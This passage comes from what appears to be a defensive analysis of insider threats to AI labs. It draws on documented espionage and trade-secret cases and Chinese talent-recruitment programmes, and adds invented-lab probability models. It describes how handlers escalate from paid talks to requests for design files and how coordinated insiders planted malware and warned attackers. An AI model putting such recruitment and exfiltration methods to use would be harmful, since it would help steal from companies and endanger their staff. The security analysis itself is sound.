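Ji was not an especially good agent. He offered to share $20,000 with a school friend if the friend would befriend aircraft engineers in Washington, but he seems to have dropped the idea. He also told Xu he had an internship at Motorola, though he had turned the offer down. An officer who runs many people at a distance cannot easily check what they tell him, so an insider under a state's direction may be less disciplined than the frameworks' highest attacker grades imply.

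In 2016 Ji joined the US Army Reserve through a programme that would speed up his application for citizenship. He hoped to obtain top-secret clearance and then a job at an agency such as the CIA or NASA. St. Eve found that the MSS had not told Ji to enlist, although a federal prosecutor at Xu's sentencing described the "placement of a spy within the United States". Ji told his handlers after he had enlisted. He was therefore an agent under direction who chose for himself where to seek access, and he does not fit neatly into any of the four types of insider.

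After Xu's arrest, an FBI agent posing as an MSS officer investigating what had gone wrong approached Ji and recorded three meetings with him in a hotel room. A jury convicted Ji of acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, among other offences, and the judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. He was released in the same exchange as Xu. To convict Ji of the foreign-agent offence, prosecutors had to prove that he acted under a foreign government's direction or control, but not that he committed theft or any other illegal act. A jury found Linwei Ding guilty of both theft and economic espionage, though only the theft convictions survived. Neither offence required proof that a state had directed him.

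The table compares four of the people whom Xu or his colleagues approached.

| Person | First contact and cover | First request | Payment | Later requests | How the contact came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE engineer | LinkedIn message from a university office | A talk on composite materials | $3,500 | Design information, a file directory, his work laptop (all after the FBI took over) | FBI investigated his trip |
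| Arthur Gau, Honeywell | University laboratory, years earlier | A talk | $5,000 and a flight in 2017 | Further talks; he sent slides ahead | Recording on Xu's phone |
| Boeing employee | Emails about an "exchange" | Information about Boeing | Travel costs, which he declined | A second invitation | He testified at Xu's trial |
| Ji Chaoqun | MSS officer at a careers fair | Join a "confidential unit" | Cash, a flight and $1,000 for reports | Background reports on nine people | Undercover FBI agent recorded him |

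### Two insiders at one site

Safran had an office in Suzhou, near Shanghai, where it worked with a Chinese company on engine parts. At Xu's trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he had recruited people inside the office and directed one of them in 2013 to put malware on the computer of a French employee who often visited. The aim was to reach Safran's network in France. The employee, Frederic Hascoet, testified that his laptop became infected during a visit in January 2014 and that the IT department had to replace its hard drive.

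A separate indictment in California describes the insiders in much more detail, but no jury has heard its accusations. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, prosecutors allege that an employee named Tian Xi received the malware from an MSS officer and installed it on 25 January 2014. A month later, foreign police told Safran about malware on its systems. Gu Gen, the head of IT and security in Suzhou, allegedly warned the conspirators the same day, and they deleted an internet domain that could have led investigators to them.

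Prosecutors did not charge Xu in California, although they told the Cincinnati court that he had taken part. None of the ten people they named in the California case was in custody when the jury convicted Xu in 2021. It is also uncertain who recruited the two employees. The trial evidence pointed to Xu, but Dark Reading's *Chinese Intel Agents Indicted for 5-Year IP Theft Campaign* reports that the indictment attributes their recruitment to Zha, the officer from the careers fair.

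If the allegations are true, this is the clearest known example of a handler coordinating insiders. Tian and Gu did different jobs that were useful only together, and neither had to find out that the other was disloyal. Such a pair is unlikely to arise by chance. For a rough estimate, suppose five of the invented lab's 200 employees handle security alerts. If insiders act independently, there is about a 0.09% chance in any year that at least one of the five and at least one other employee turn against the lab. If a state approaches 20 employees, including two of the five, the yearly chance is about 1.2%, thirteen times as high.

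Choosing approvers at random would not have stopped this operation, because nobody is asked to approve the installation of malware. Keeping the warning away from the affected site would have helped more. A lab that learns of an intrusion could restrict the news to a few people at headquarters until it knows which accounts the attacker used, and could have somebody outside the local IT team examine the machines. The attackers wanted data from France and the United States but allegedly found their helpers in a branch office, as one would expect if headquarters is better protected.

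### Officials, employers and hired identities

Saudi Arabia allegedly recruited two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah. Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, so his contact with Saudi officials looked like part of his job. He received a luxury watch and money through a foreign bank account. A jury convicted Abouammo. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him, and the charges against him remain unproven.

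Xu had to invent a reason to meet engineers, whereas Saudi officials were already Twitter's customers. AI labs are closer to Twitter in this respect, because they sell to governments and negotiate with them over data centres, and some of their staff meet foreign officials every week. If these employees had to report every foreign contact, most of their reports would be routine. Their managers would learn more from unusual features of a contact, such as a gift, a private payment or a question about something outside the employee's role. Alfozan's reported contact with a Saudi minister is also difficult to interpret because contact with officials can be routine.

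South Korean prosecutors have charged engineers who left Samsung for Chinese chipmakers, sometimes after one employer had hired several of them. No single engineer knows all the many steps in making chips, so a company trying to catch up has a commercial reason to hire a team, and that reason is enough to explain the recruitment. To show that a state directed it, prosecutors would need evidence of instructions, not just of a government subsidy or shareholding.

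Open hiring can still defeat compartmentalization, which works well against secret recruitment. In the earlier example of a method divided among three compartments, a state had a 2.7% chance of secretly recruiting someone in each, because only 5% of the people it approached would accept. More people might accept a job offer, which is legal and may be flattering. If 20% of the same people would accept one, the chance of hiring someone from each compartment rises to 49%. The new employer would then have every part of the method, provided that the people it hired were willing to use what they knew.

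North Korean remote workers are the closest example of a placed insider. They apply for ordinary software jobs under false or borrowed identities, and accomplices in the employer's country may keep the company laptops running there so the workers appear local. They mainly aim to earn wages for the North Korean state, although some have also stolen data or demanded money from their employers.

This kind of placement is much less selective than Kim Philby's. A state that mainly wants salaries can accept any employer and tolerate most of its applicants being rejected or dismissed. If one application in a hundred succeeds, a thousand applications produce ten employees. RAND did not include placement until its fourth security level, but its estimates concerned a single operation against a single company. A lab that hires remotely may face repeated, low-effort attempts well before it attracts a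 carefully prepared agent.

The defences against these workers are also unusually simple. The lab can interview candidates in person, compare them with their documents, and hand over the laptop face to face. These checks would not have caught the GE engineer or Abouammo, who were who they claimed to be. A programme that looks for grievances or sudden changes in behaviour would find little to flag in an employee who has worked under a false name since his first day.

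A fraudulent employee who wants only a salary could still do serious harm if he gained access to a lab's code. His superiors abroad, who already give him orders, might decide that the code is worth more than his wages and tell him to steal it. That decision would make him a spy, and the lab could not observe it.

### What carries over to AI labs

Xu needed someone who understood composite fan blades, and few people did. Access can be far wider at software companies. According to *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (Poritz, 2026), many of the 105 documents in Ding's trial were open to more than 160,000 Google employees. When access is that broad, a recruiter can look for the most willing employee, regardless of expertise. If a lab compartmentalised its information, the recruiter would have to target specialists again. A lab can brief and support specialists more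 easily because there are fewer of them, but a recruiter can also find them more easily because their names appear on papers and conference programmes.

Xu depended on aviation experts to tell him what to request and to judge what he received. Some of them worked for state-owned companies that had an obvious use for the results. An intelligence service that wanted AI training methods would need similar help from AI researchers. It could probably find that help, but if the best researchers worked for private companies, their employers might not share the service's goals. A stolen method would be of little use unless someone with enough computing power was willing to try it.

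Pay differs even more. The GE engineer's $3,500 would be about three days' pay for an engineer on the $385,000 salary that Alfozan reportedly earned at OpenAI, so small fees would presumably tempt such a person less. But Xu had room to offer far more, since the $3,500 and the $7,000 he carried to Brussels together come to about 0.01% of the $107 million that GE said it cost to develop an engine.

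The fee may not have been the main attraction. Xu's side paid the GE engineer $3,500 for a lecture, not for the design of a fan blade, and paying a lecturer is normal. In the bribery game that Laszka and colleagues studied, each employee has a single price for a secret. But a person who would refuse any sum for the secret itself may accept a modest fee for a talk, and then find the next request only slightly worse. High salaries make an outright bribe more expensive, but they do much less to protect against an invitation that an employee would happily accept for nothing.

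AI researchers receive many such invitations. Their field has long rewarded publishing and presenting, and a researcher who visits a university to discuss her work is usually doing only that. GE's engineer knew he had signed an agreement restricting what he could say, and he still did not mention his trip. A lab with looser habits could expect even fewer reports if it only told its staff to be careful. It would do better to ask them whether a host has paid them privately, wanted slides in advance, or later asked for internal documents, all of which happened in these cases. Honest hosts often do the first two, so a report should lead to a conversation, not an investigation.

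File size matters most when the target is model weights. Xu planned to receive a laptop and copy its contents onto a drive, and GE's designs were evidently small enough for this. The same plan would not have worked for stealing a two-terabyte model from a lab that keeps its weights off laptops, however cooperative the engineer. The lab would still have lost any code, notes and messages on the machine. The file directory that Xu requested first would also have been valuable, because file names can reveal which experiments a lab has run and which it considers important enough to repeat.

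Belgian police also found a photograph of a handwritten note with a diagram and detailed questions about GE's fan blades. Xu expected to meet the engineer in a café, where he could have asked those questions. Spoken answers to similar questions would be enough to reveal most AI training methods.

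## Studies of China's recruitment system

Yanjun Xu's diary covers one officer's work against one industry, and analysts of Chinese intelligence disagree about how typical his methods were. One school holds that China relies on large numbers of amateurs who each bring home a little information, in which case a lab would look for many small leaks. Critics reply that Chinese officers recruit agents much as other countries' officers do, and that a separate, larger effort rewards people who acquire foreign technology on their own initiative. If they are right, a lab would look for a recruiter or for an employee with a business plan.

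### A thousand grains of sand

The amateur theory takes its name from a story that circulated for years among American counterintelligence officers. In the story, several countries want to study a beach. Russia lands divers from a submarine at night to fetch buckets of sand, and the United States photographs the beach from satellites. China sends a thousand tourists to pick up one grain each, and learns the most about it. Mattis's *A Guide to Chinese Intelligence Operations* (2015) traces the story to the 1980s, when the FBI noticed many Chinese visitors gathering apparently random information with little direction. Chinese officials approached many of these visitors after they returned home.

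Paul Moore, a former FBI analyst, developed the idea into an account of how the MSS, Xu's ministry, works abroad. In his view, the ministry approaches thousands of potential sources instead of concentrating on a few. It has no conventional stations of officers posing as diplomats, which leaves the FBI with fewer people to follow. It prefers sources without obvious personal weaknesses and seldom pays them, though it lets them profit as go-betweens in illegal deals. Moore also thought it favours people of Chinese descent and appeals to their patriotism and family obligations.

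If Moore is right, several common defences against insiders would work poorly. Screening employees for debts and grudges would miss most of the ministry's sources, investigators would find few payments to trace, and each leak might be too small to set off an alarm.

But small leaks are useful only if somebody can put them together. Unlike grains of sand, the details of a training method depend on each other. A hundred remarks from a hundred engineers might include the same detail thirty times and omit the one that makes the method work. Somebody who understood AI training would have to notice the gap and send a collector to fill it, and the collection would then no longer be random.

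Mattis mainly objects that the story merges several professional organisations into one crowd. The MSS and military intelligence recruit agents. Journalists at the state news agency write confidential reports for officials, the Communist Party's United Front Work Department builds political influence, and the education ministry keeps track of students abroad. Many of these people are not intelligence officers and do not work like them. An observer who counts all their activity as spying will conclude that most Chinese spies are amateurs.

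*Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States* (Mattis, 2016), testimony to a US congressional commission, also challenges a linguistic argument for the theory. Some Western writers had claimed that Chinese agencies collect intelligence and information indiscriminately because the Chinese language does not distinguish between them. Mattis quotes a common Chinese definition of intelligence as the knowledge needed to solve a specific problem. It comes from Qian Xuesen, a US-trained rocket scientist who helped to organise China's collection of foreign science. Xu's detailed questions about fan blades are much closer to that definition than to a random search.

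Past cases also contradict some of Moore's account. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a US government translator, worked for Chinese intelligence for almost forty years before his arrest in 1985 and may have received more than $1 million. He used traditional methods, posting a letter to an address in Hong Kong to arrange a meeting and then handing documents to a courier in Canada. However, Mattis acknowledges that known cases are a small share of the total and may not include the most sophisticated operations.

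The two analysts disagree mainly about who organises the collection, not about how much of it there is. Both write that Chinese operations have depended more on persistence and volume than on skill. Mattis also accepts that Chinese services have targeted overseas Chinese communities. He attributes this to the services' first duty, protecting the party and the state, which leads them to watch exiles and minorities.

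Mattis also explains how a professional operation can look amateurish. When he testified, Chinese officers still did most of their recruiting inside China and relied on go-betweens abroad. Chinese military intelligence recruited Kuo Tai-Shen, a furniture salesman from Louisiana, on a business trip to China in the 1990s. Kuo had no access to American secrets, but his handlers encouraged him to cultivate people who did. He recruited James Fondren, who worked for the US Pacific Command, and Gregg Bergersen, who worked for a Pentagon agency and believed that Kuo represented Taiwan. The handlers met Kuo only in China, so an investigator in the United States would have seen a salesman and his well-placed friends but not the officers directing him.

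An amateurish thief at an AI lab could likewise have a professional handler abroad, or no handler. The number of amateurs investigators catch is therefore weak evidence in the dispute. Mattis's evidence is also about a decade old. He expected Chinese services to recruit abroad more often and more skillfully, and Xu's trip to Belgium two years later is consistent with that prediction.

### A market for foreign technology

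The state-incentivised type comes from another part of Mattis's argument. He writes that Beijing has in effect created market incentives for economic espionage in strategic industries, and that many people have seen state support as a way to get ahead. The intelligence services do not run the largest part of China's effort to acquire foreign science and technology. The Cox Committee, a US congressional inquiry, similarly found in the 1990s that much Chinese collection was independent of the MSS.

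Much of this effort is legal. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China leads a system that catalogues foreign publications and prepares briefings for Chinese researchers. According to Mattis, some people who work in the system say foreign information cuts research costs by 40 to 50% and research time by 60 to 70%. They have an interest in giving a high estimate, but the savings are plausible because researchers can learn from published work instead of repeating it.

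Mattis's example of an illegal response is Jin Hanjuan, a Motorola employee whom US authorities arrested at the airport. He writes that she was trying to leave the country with company secrets worth several hundred million dollars, either to start a business or to improve her standing at a Chinese telecommunications firm that also supplied the army. She may be the Motorola engineer RAND cited as an example of candidate placement. If so, Mattis used her case to illustrate an employee stealing for her own career, and RAND used it to illustrate a state planting an agent.

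Unlike the tourists on the beach, people who respond to a market choose something valuable because they expect to profit from it. Mattis describes many technology collectors as amateurs at intelligence work but experts in their own subjects, who know exactly what they need. They often want a component that solves a particular problem, partly because companies guard components less closely than complete systems. At an AI lab, such a person might ignore the weights and copy the data-cleaning code, as Hollis did in the invented example.

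Nobody approaches employees in such a market, but a state's offer can still influence many of them at once. Suppose that in one year out of five, a state announces new funding for the work that the invented 200-employee lab does. Each employee becomes an insider with probability 0.0005 in an ordinary year and 0.003 in a year with an announcement. The average is again 0.2 insiders a year, so the results are comparable with those of the two earlier models.

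| Model | At least one insider in a year | Two or more | Chance of a second, once the lab has found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent employees | 18% | 1.7% | 10% |
| Public offer | 17% | 2.8% | 17% |
| Recruitment campaign | 13% | 5.3% | 41% |

A lab that catches an employee who stole in response to an offer has more reason to look for a second thief than if her motive was purely private, but much less than if a recruiter was involved. How much more depends on how strongly the offer affects people. If employees stole only in years with an announcement, with probability 0.005, the results would be almost identical to those of the campaign.

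When a state invites applications instead of approaching employees, loyal employees have no recruiter to report. But the state has to tell people what it will fund, so a lab can often read the offer too. If a programme invites proposals on making AI chips work together, for example, the lab can check who has recently copied files on that subject.

American economic espionage law suits the state-incentivised type well. Xiaoqing Zheng worked at GE's power business from 2008 to 2018, specialising in turbine sealing technology. He sought money and partners for his own companies from Chinese government bodies and universities, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Zheng*. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage after a four-week trial, the Justice Department reported in *Former GE Power Engineer Convicted of Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*. The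 jury did not convict him on several other counts, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

Zheng argued on appeal that the law requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Zheng* (2024). Ding later made the same argument, and the judge in his case also rejected it.

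### Paid programmes

China's best-known offer was the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fiber Laser Expert Convicted by Federal Jury of Economic Espionage*, it targeted people born in China who had moved to the United States to study or work in science and technology. It promised millions of dollars of investment to recipients who returned, so an engineer who wanted to start a company could get funding from the government.

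The plan seems to have reached beyond Chinese emigrants. In January 2020, US authorities arrested Charles Lieber, an American nanotechnology expert at Harvard, and charged him with hiding his participation in it, according to The Strategist's *Turning the spotlight on China's global effort to recruit scientists* (2020). The charge did not allege theft. A researcher can take foreign money without stealing anything, and can break her employer's rules just by not disclosing it.

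The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank founded by the Australian government, counts more than 200 Chinese talent programmes. Its report *Hunting the phoenix* (Joske, 2020) cites official Chinese statistics showing that the programmes attracted almost 60,000 professionals from overseas between 2008 and 2016, or about 6,700 a year. ASPI's publication The Strategist reported this as "more than 60,000 scientists", which is a slight overstatement because the official figure was lower and a professional need not be a scientist.

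Joske writes that the programmes are widely associated with misconduct, intellectual property theft or espionage. These are very different offences, and a lab needs to know which it faces. A disclosure rule directly addresses misconduct such as hiding a second salary, but someone who intends to steal code is unlikely to fill in the disclosure form honestly. An undisclosed post is a reason to ask questions, but it is not evidence that the person holding it has stolen anything.

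A programme's selection criteria can make theft more tempting. Suppose Hollis has to submit a business plan, and the reviewers prefer companies that could begin production soon. She would need three years using only her own skills, but one year if she used the lab's code. If the reviewers fund her, other applicants may learn that promising quick results works.

Conflicts can also arise without any copying. If Hollis accepts a part-time post abroad while she still works at the lab, both employers' contracts may claim her inventions. She might have an idea on a Saturday that draws on experiments she ran for the lab during the week. Whatever she did with the idea, she could then break one of the contracts without planning to steal anything. A lab that learns of the post before she accepts it can ask to see the contract and settle who owns what.

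### Ji Wang's application

Court proceedings against Ji Wang connect a theft to a talent programme much more closely than the evidence against Linwei Ding does. Wang was born in China and moved to the United States in 1998 to work for Corning, which makes glass and optical fibre. From 2002 to 2007, he worked on an $11.4 million project by Corning and DARPA, the US military's research agency, to make fibre lasers more than a thousand times as powerful. DARPA wanted laser weapons that could shoot down drones and missiles.

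Around 1 July 2016, Wang stole hundreds of files from the project. According to the Justice Department, they included manufacturing secrets that would have let him make many kinds of specialised fibre. He had applied for a Thousand Talents award ten days earlier, and won one two months later. Ding, by contrast, applied to his programme only after his known uploads had ended.

The ten days make it very likely that Wang had the state's offer in mind when he took the files, but the award was not his only incentive. Since at least 2014, he had been negotiating with Chinese government entities that would have invested tens of millions of dollars in a fibre business and become shareholders. He might have taken the files for those investors even without the talent programme.

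Prosecutors also had a business plan that Wang submitted to a Chinese government entity, in which he wrote that the fibres could go on military vehicles, including tanks, and might decide who won a battle. Other plans showed that he meant to build the company on the stolen files. Wang was already offering government entities a share in his company when he took the files, which is clearer evidence of intent than prosecutors had for Ding's uploads.

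*Foreign Influence*, by the law firm Choate, reports that a grand jury's indictment of Wang became public in July 2021. In November 2025, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and of attempting both. The court scheduled his sentencing for 15 April 2026. Law enforcement had intervened before he could start the company, so no Chinese factory used the files.

Wang fits the state-incentivised type better than anyone else prosecutors have linked to a talent programme in these cases. The Justice Department describes an application, a theft, an award and two years of negotiation, but no official who asked for Corning's files and no programme reviewer who knew that his plans depended on stolen data. Such evidence could exist, since officials would have had many chances during the talks to say what they wanted. The account comes from a press release about the verdict,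 so it presents the prosecution's view, and an appeal could change the result.

Corning could have disrupted the theft without knowing about Wang's negotiations, since the project had ended nine years before he took its files. If a lab withdraws access when people change projects, a later thief would have to ask for it back, and the request would be easy to notice. AI methods become outdated faster than manufacturing secrets, but an old experiment can still save a competitor months by showing that an idea does not work.

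### Recruitment stations and associations

The Chinese Communist Party contracts some of the work of publicising these programmes abroad to overseas organisations or individuals, which ASPI calls talent-recruitment stations. Groups within the United Front often supervise the stations, according to *ASPI Report Establishes China Has 600 Overseas Stations to 'Recruit' Scientific Talent*, a summary by CCAS, an Indian research centre. The stations' work extends well beyond the Thousand Talents Plan.

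Joske identified 600 recruitment stations, including at least 146 in the United States and others in Germany, Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. China had begun opening stations by 2006 and opened more than 115 in 2018, according to the American Security Council Foundation's *How China Targets Scientists via Global Network of Recruiting Stations*.

Local hometown, business, professional and alumni associations typically run the recruitment stations, although the word "station" suggests a government office. A member may join to find a flat or a job and never learn that her association has a contract to run one. The United Front's main task is political influence, so its involvement is not proof of an intelligence operation.

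Several publications have repeated the figure of 600 stations, including *China's Science Talent Recruitment Program Draws Fresh Attention*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Chemistry World's *China has 600 outposts across the world to recruit scientists*. Both take the figure from Joske's work, so they do not independently confirm it, and Chemistry World presents the network as a claim by ASPI. The figure also does not measure how many people the stations recruit, since one might recruit dozens while another might sign a contract and do nothing.

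Mattis writes that China's Overseas Chinese Affairs Office sponsors professional associations and that its education ministry supports associations of students and scholars. Both bodies helped to mobilise Chinese people abroad for public displays of support during the 2008 Olympic torch relay. This is good evidence that officials can reach many members quickly, but very weak evidence that members would steal for them, because attending a rally is lawful and carries little risk.

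An association's recruiting could lead to a theft in a few steps. An association with a contract might hold a dinner at which a speaker describes a funding programme. An engineer might ask for details, later apply, and copy her employer's code to improve her chances. Joske's research documents the contracts and the recruiting, and in the Wang case a theft took place ten days after an application. But the account of Wang's conviction mentions no association, so it does not show that one led to the theft.

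An association could also help an intelligence officer choose targets. Xu paid Ji Chaoqun to buy background reports on nine scientists. A professional association's membership list might contain much of the same information, including each member's employer and field, and the officer could get it without the association's leaders knowing why he wanted it. Conference programmes and professional networking sites provide similar details about people who don't belong to an association.

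An association is what engineers call a coupling factor: its members may work at different labs and never discuss their jobs, yet all of them may hear the same offer in the same week. If one member responds by stealing, other labs have some reason to check their own logs for that period, but not to investigate every member. Investigating everyone could lose the labs the help of members who declined the offer.

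### Visits, contests and scholarships

Many Chinese research institutes invite foreign experts to visit, and a few of them belong to the intelligence services. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, for example, is an MSS bureau that works as a think tank. Mattis reports that it regularly receives foreign visitors, sends delegations abroad and places analysts on visiting fellowships. Its researchers mostly read public sources and interview people. Officers posing as academics have only occasionally run secret agents.

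A university's name, such as the one on Xu's invitation to the GE engineer, therefore reveals little about the purpose of a visit. Officers also often use local government offices with uninformative names as cover, such as Shanghai Municipal Government Office No. 7, according to Mattis. A lab could check that an institution exists and that the host works there, but officers can hold jobs at genuine institutes, and an invented office can have a name bland enough to seem real.

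Travel to China carries a further risk, because the security services have more resources there than abroad to watch visitors and examine their devices, as Xu's colleagues did in hotel rooms. In the American cases that Mattis examined, the agents had all spent substantial time in China. A lab can reduce this risk by lending travellers a laptop and phone with no internal files. If the rule covers every employee and many destinations, the lab doesn't have to judge anybody's loyalty.

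Recruitment may also move faster than Nevo's account of small favours suggests. Mattis learned from interviews with individuals and foreign intelligence services that Chinese officers were willing to propose spying within one to three meetings, offering immediate payment and promising more. His interviewees may not be typical, and Xu waited months before asking the GE engineer for design information. But if some approaches succeed in three meetings, a lab that asks its staff about foreign contacts once a year will often ask too late, and a short conversation after each trip would be more useful.

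A contest can identify people who are likely to accept recruitment. Glenn Duffie Shriver, a recent American graduate living in China, entered an essay competition on US-China relations. Chinese intelligence, probably the MSS, had set it up to find people with long-term potential. Shriver met several times with a young officer and also met at least one or two others. They paid him $70,000 to seek work in the US government. He failed the State Department's examination twice, and US authorities arrested him in 2010 while he was trying to join the CIA.

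In the campaign model, a recruiter most needs to find susceptible people before revealing his purpose. The competition made this possible because entrants chose themselves and their essays revealed their opinions. A coding contest or an AI safety essay prize could work the same way, although nothing in Shriver's case suggests that such contests are usually a cover for spies. A sponsor who offers a winner private meetings and large payments for unclear work deserves more suspicion than the contest itself.

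Shriver's failures are also relevant to how easily a state can place an insider. RAND's experts estimated that a top-priority state operation would place a candidate at a typical technology company more than 80% of the time. Mattis describes the Chinese practice of directing recruits into useful jobs as having a "very mixed record of success". The two judgements concern different targets, since the CIA vets applicants far more strictly than most companies do. Even so, they suggest that an agent's own ability can limit an operation, however much the state spends on it. A candidate like Shriver would probably have failed an AI lab's hiring tests before any background check began.

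Students who go abroad on state scholarships are another possible channel. The education ministry keeps track of Chinese students overseas, and officials in the 1980s approached and questioned many travellers after they returned home. This does not show that students had instructions to steal, and the FBI's impression at the time was that the travellers had little direction.

A requirement to report on one's studies could still cause trouble at an AI lab. A doctoral student whose state scholarship requires a progress report might spend a summer as an intern on a training team. Describing her university research would be harmless, but an honest account of her summer might include an unpublished method, and she might not realise that she had disclosed anything important. The lab could agree with her in advance what she may write, which would protect both her and the method. It could do the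 same for an intern whose professor expects a report.

### Recruitment without theft

Most governments want skilled people to move to their countries, and companies routinely recruit across borders. Corning attracted Wang from China with a job. Joske accepts that talent recruitment "isn't inherently problematic", as Times Higher Education's *‘More scrutiny needed’ on Chinese talent recruitment* reports. He argues that China's programmes differ from other countries' in their scale, organisation and level of associated misconduct.

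The number of programmes and stations supports his point about scale and organisation. Misconduct is harder to compare, because that requires knowing how often recruits to other countries' programmes hide payments or take documents, and how thoroughly anyone has investigated.

China presents its recruitment as economic policy. According to a Reuters report cited by CSET, President Xi Jinping said the country would bring in "world class research teams" to advance innovation and promote growth. The statement fairly describes what such programmes can do legally, but it does not address the accusation that they also reward theft. China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Joske's findings.

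The official figure of 60,000 recruits covers people who accepted an offer, whether or not they broke a law. Many of them may have contributed only their training and experience, which belong to them.

A talent programme can draw a large share of an industry's thieves even though almost all of its applicants are honest. Suppose an industry has 10,000 engineers, of whom 300 apply to a programme. Three of the applicants steal from their employers, and so do three of the other 9,700 engineers. Half of the thieves are therefore applicants, and an applicant is about 32 times as likely to steal as anyone else, yet 99% of applicants steal nothing. If employers dismissed all 300 applicants, they would lose 297 honest engineers and still employ three thieves.

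Some people have been wrongly suspected. When a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on talent programmes in November 2019, the civil rights group Advancing Justice | AAJC objected to how the FBI was investigating them. In its *Testimony on “Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China’s Talent Recruitment Plans”* (2019), the group acknowledged that the Chinese government sometimes engages in economic espionage, but raised concerns about surveillance, profiling and false prosecutions.

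These concerns matter to a lab that relies on disclosure. An engineer who expects an application to end her career will not mention it, and the lab will know only about the applicants it catches. If disclosure instead leads to a conversation about what she may take with her, most applicants have a good reason to speak. The lab can then pay closer attention to anyone who hides an application and copies files in the same month, which is roughly what Wang did.

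## What counts of past cases show

Ji Wang applied for a state award ten days before he stole Corning's files, but one case cannot show how often insiders respond to offers, take orders or act alone. Several research centres have collected past cases and recorded how each began. In an American collection of spy cases, someone else had recruited 42% of the spies. In a broader collection of malicious insiders, the figure is 14%. Both figures may be accurate, because the collections cover very different people.

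### Americans who spied

The US Department of Defense set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) in 1986, after the capture of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had betrayed secrets for 20 years and led a spy ring. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses PERSEREC's database to study 209 American citizens. Most had passed government secrets to a foreign state or tried to. The others had leaked secrets to the public, acted as foreign agents, broken export controls or stolen trade secrets. PERSEREC's researchers coded the cases mainly from published accounts such as news reports and biographies, and Herbig grouped them by when the spying began.

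| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) |
| Recruited by a friend or relative | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) |
| Intercepted before passing anything on | 6 (9%) | 29 (39%) | 19 (28%) |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 (37%) | 19 (26%) | 12 (18%) |

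Over the whole period, 58% volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 28%, and friends or relatives recruited 14%. Volunteers outnumbered recruits in all three periods, though only narrowly in the first. Their share was highest in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and usually failed. The difference in their share between the first and last periods comes to about five people, which is weak evidence of a lasting change. The share recruited by foreign services changed more, falling from 39% to 24%.

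A volunteer is not necessarily a lone insider. Volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy. If the embassy accepts the offer, an intelligence officer can start telling the volunteer what to steal, and the volunteer then works much as a recruit does. About three-quarters of the 209 passed on information, usually to a foreign state. The 58% is therefore the share who took the first step themselves, and the share still acting alone when investigators caught them was probably much lower.

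Some volunteers had no foreign handler because they did not want one. In seven instances since 1990, Americans gave or tried to give secrets to journalists or the public. The database has included more such people over time. Traditional espionage for a foreign government made up 95% of the cases that began in the 1980s but 78% of those that began later. Changes in who volunteers may therefore partly reflect whom prosecutors and researchers now regard as spies.

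Friends and relatives recruited 30 people, more than half as many as foreign intelligence services did. A lab that asks its staff to report unusual approaches from strangers would probably not hear about this kind of recruitment. An engineer may report a consultant who offers her money on LinkedIn, but she is much less likely to report an approach from her brother.

A search for unexplained income would also have missed many past spies. Herbig found that 68% of the people who began spying after 1990 received no payment. Investigators intercepted some of them before they could be paid, but even if all of those people were unpaid, so were roughly half of the rest. Money was a motive for 28% of this group and divided loyalties for 22%.

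### Volunteers who met the FBI first

Volunteers have to find a buyer, which exposes them to a risk that recruits avoid. According to Herbig, the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of embassies that volunteers are likely to approach and tries to tap their telephones. A volunteer may also offer his secrets to an undercover agent. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, retired after losing his access to classified work and took technical data on military satellites with him. He sold two thumb drives for $5,000 to a man he thought represented China but who worked for the FBI.

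Orr's case is weak evidence about Chinese recruitment because the supposed Chinese buyer was American. Yet a researcher counting attempts to supply China could reasonably include him. Herbig's figures, which combine attempts with completed transfers, rank China first among recipients since 1990, with 15, ahead of Russia with 9 and Cuba with 7. They show where Americans sent secrets or hoped to send them, not how many people each country recruited.

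Leaving out the insiders who were intercepted could even reverse the balance between volunteers and recruits. Investigators stopped 54 of the 209 before they passed anything on. If all 54 were volunteers, those who succeeded would have included 66 volunteers and 87 recruits, making recruits the majority at 57%. This is an extreme assumption, since investigators will have intercepted some recruits too. But a lab cares most about insiders who succeed, and the overall share of volunteers may be a misleading guide to the share in that group.

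### Infiltrators in British cases

Deliberate placement appears to be much rarer than recruitment. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, reports that a 2013 study found that 6% of insider incidents were deliberate infiltrations. This was very probably the Insider Data Collection Study by Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that advised organisations on security. That study analysed insider acts from the UK and overseas, according to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*.

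The 6% figure counts placed insiders, but it does not show how many of the other 94% were lone, state-incentivised or state-directed. CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), cites the study in *Personnel Security* (2015) for acts by employees who meant no harm when they joined but whose loyalties later changed. An employee's loyalties may change because she resents her manager or because a foreign officer has spent a year befriending her.

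The British figure of 6% is also more than a decade old, and it could be too low for a lab that hires remotely. North Korea's remote workers have since shown how cheaply a state can place people. A few hundred successful applications could considerably raise the share of insiders who were placed, even if the number of carefully trained agents planted by intelligence services did not rise.

### Insiders who recruit their colleagues

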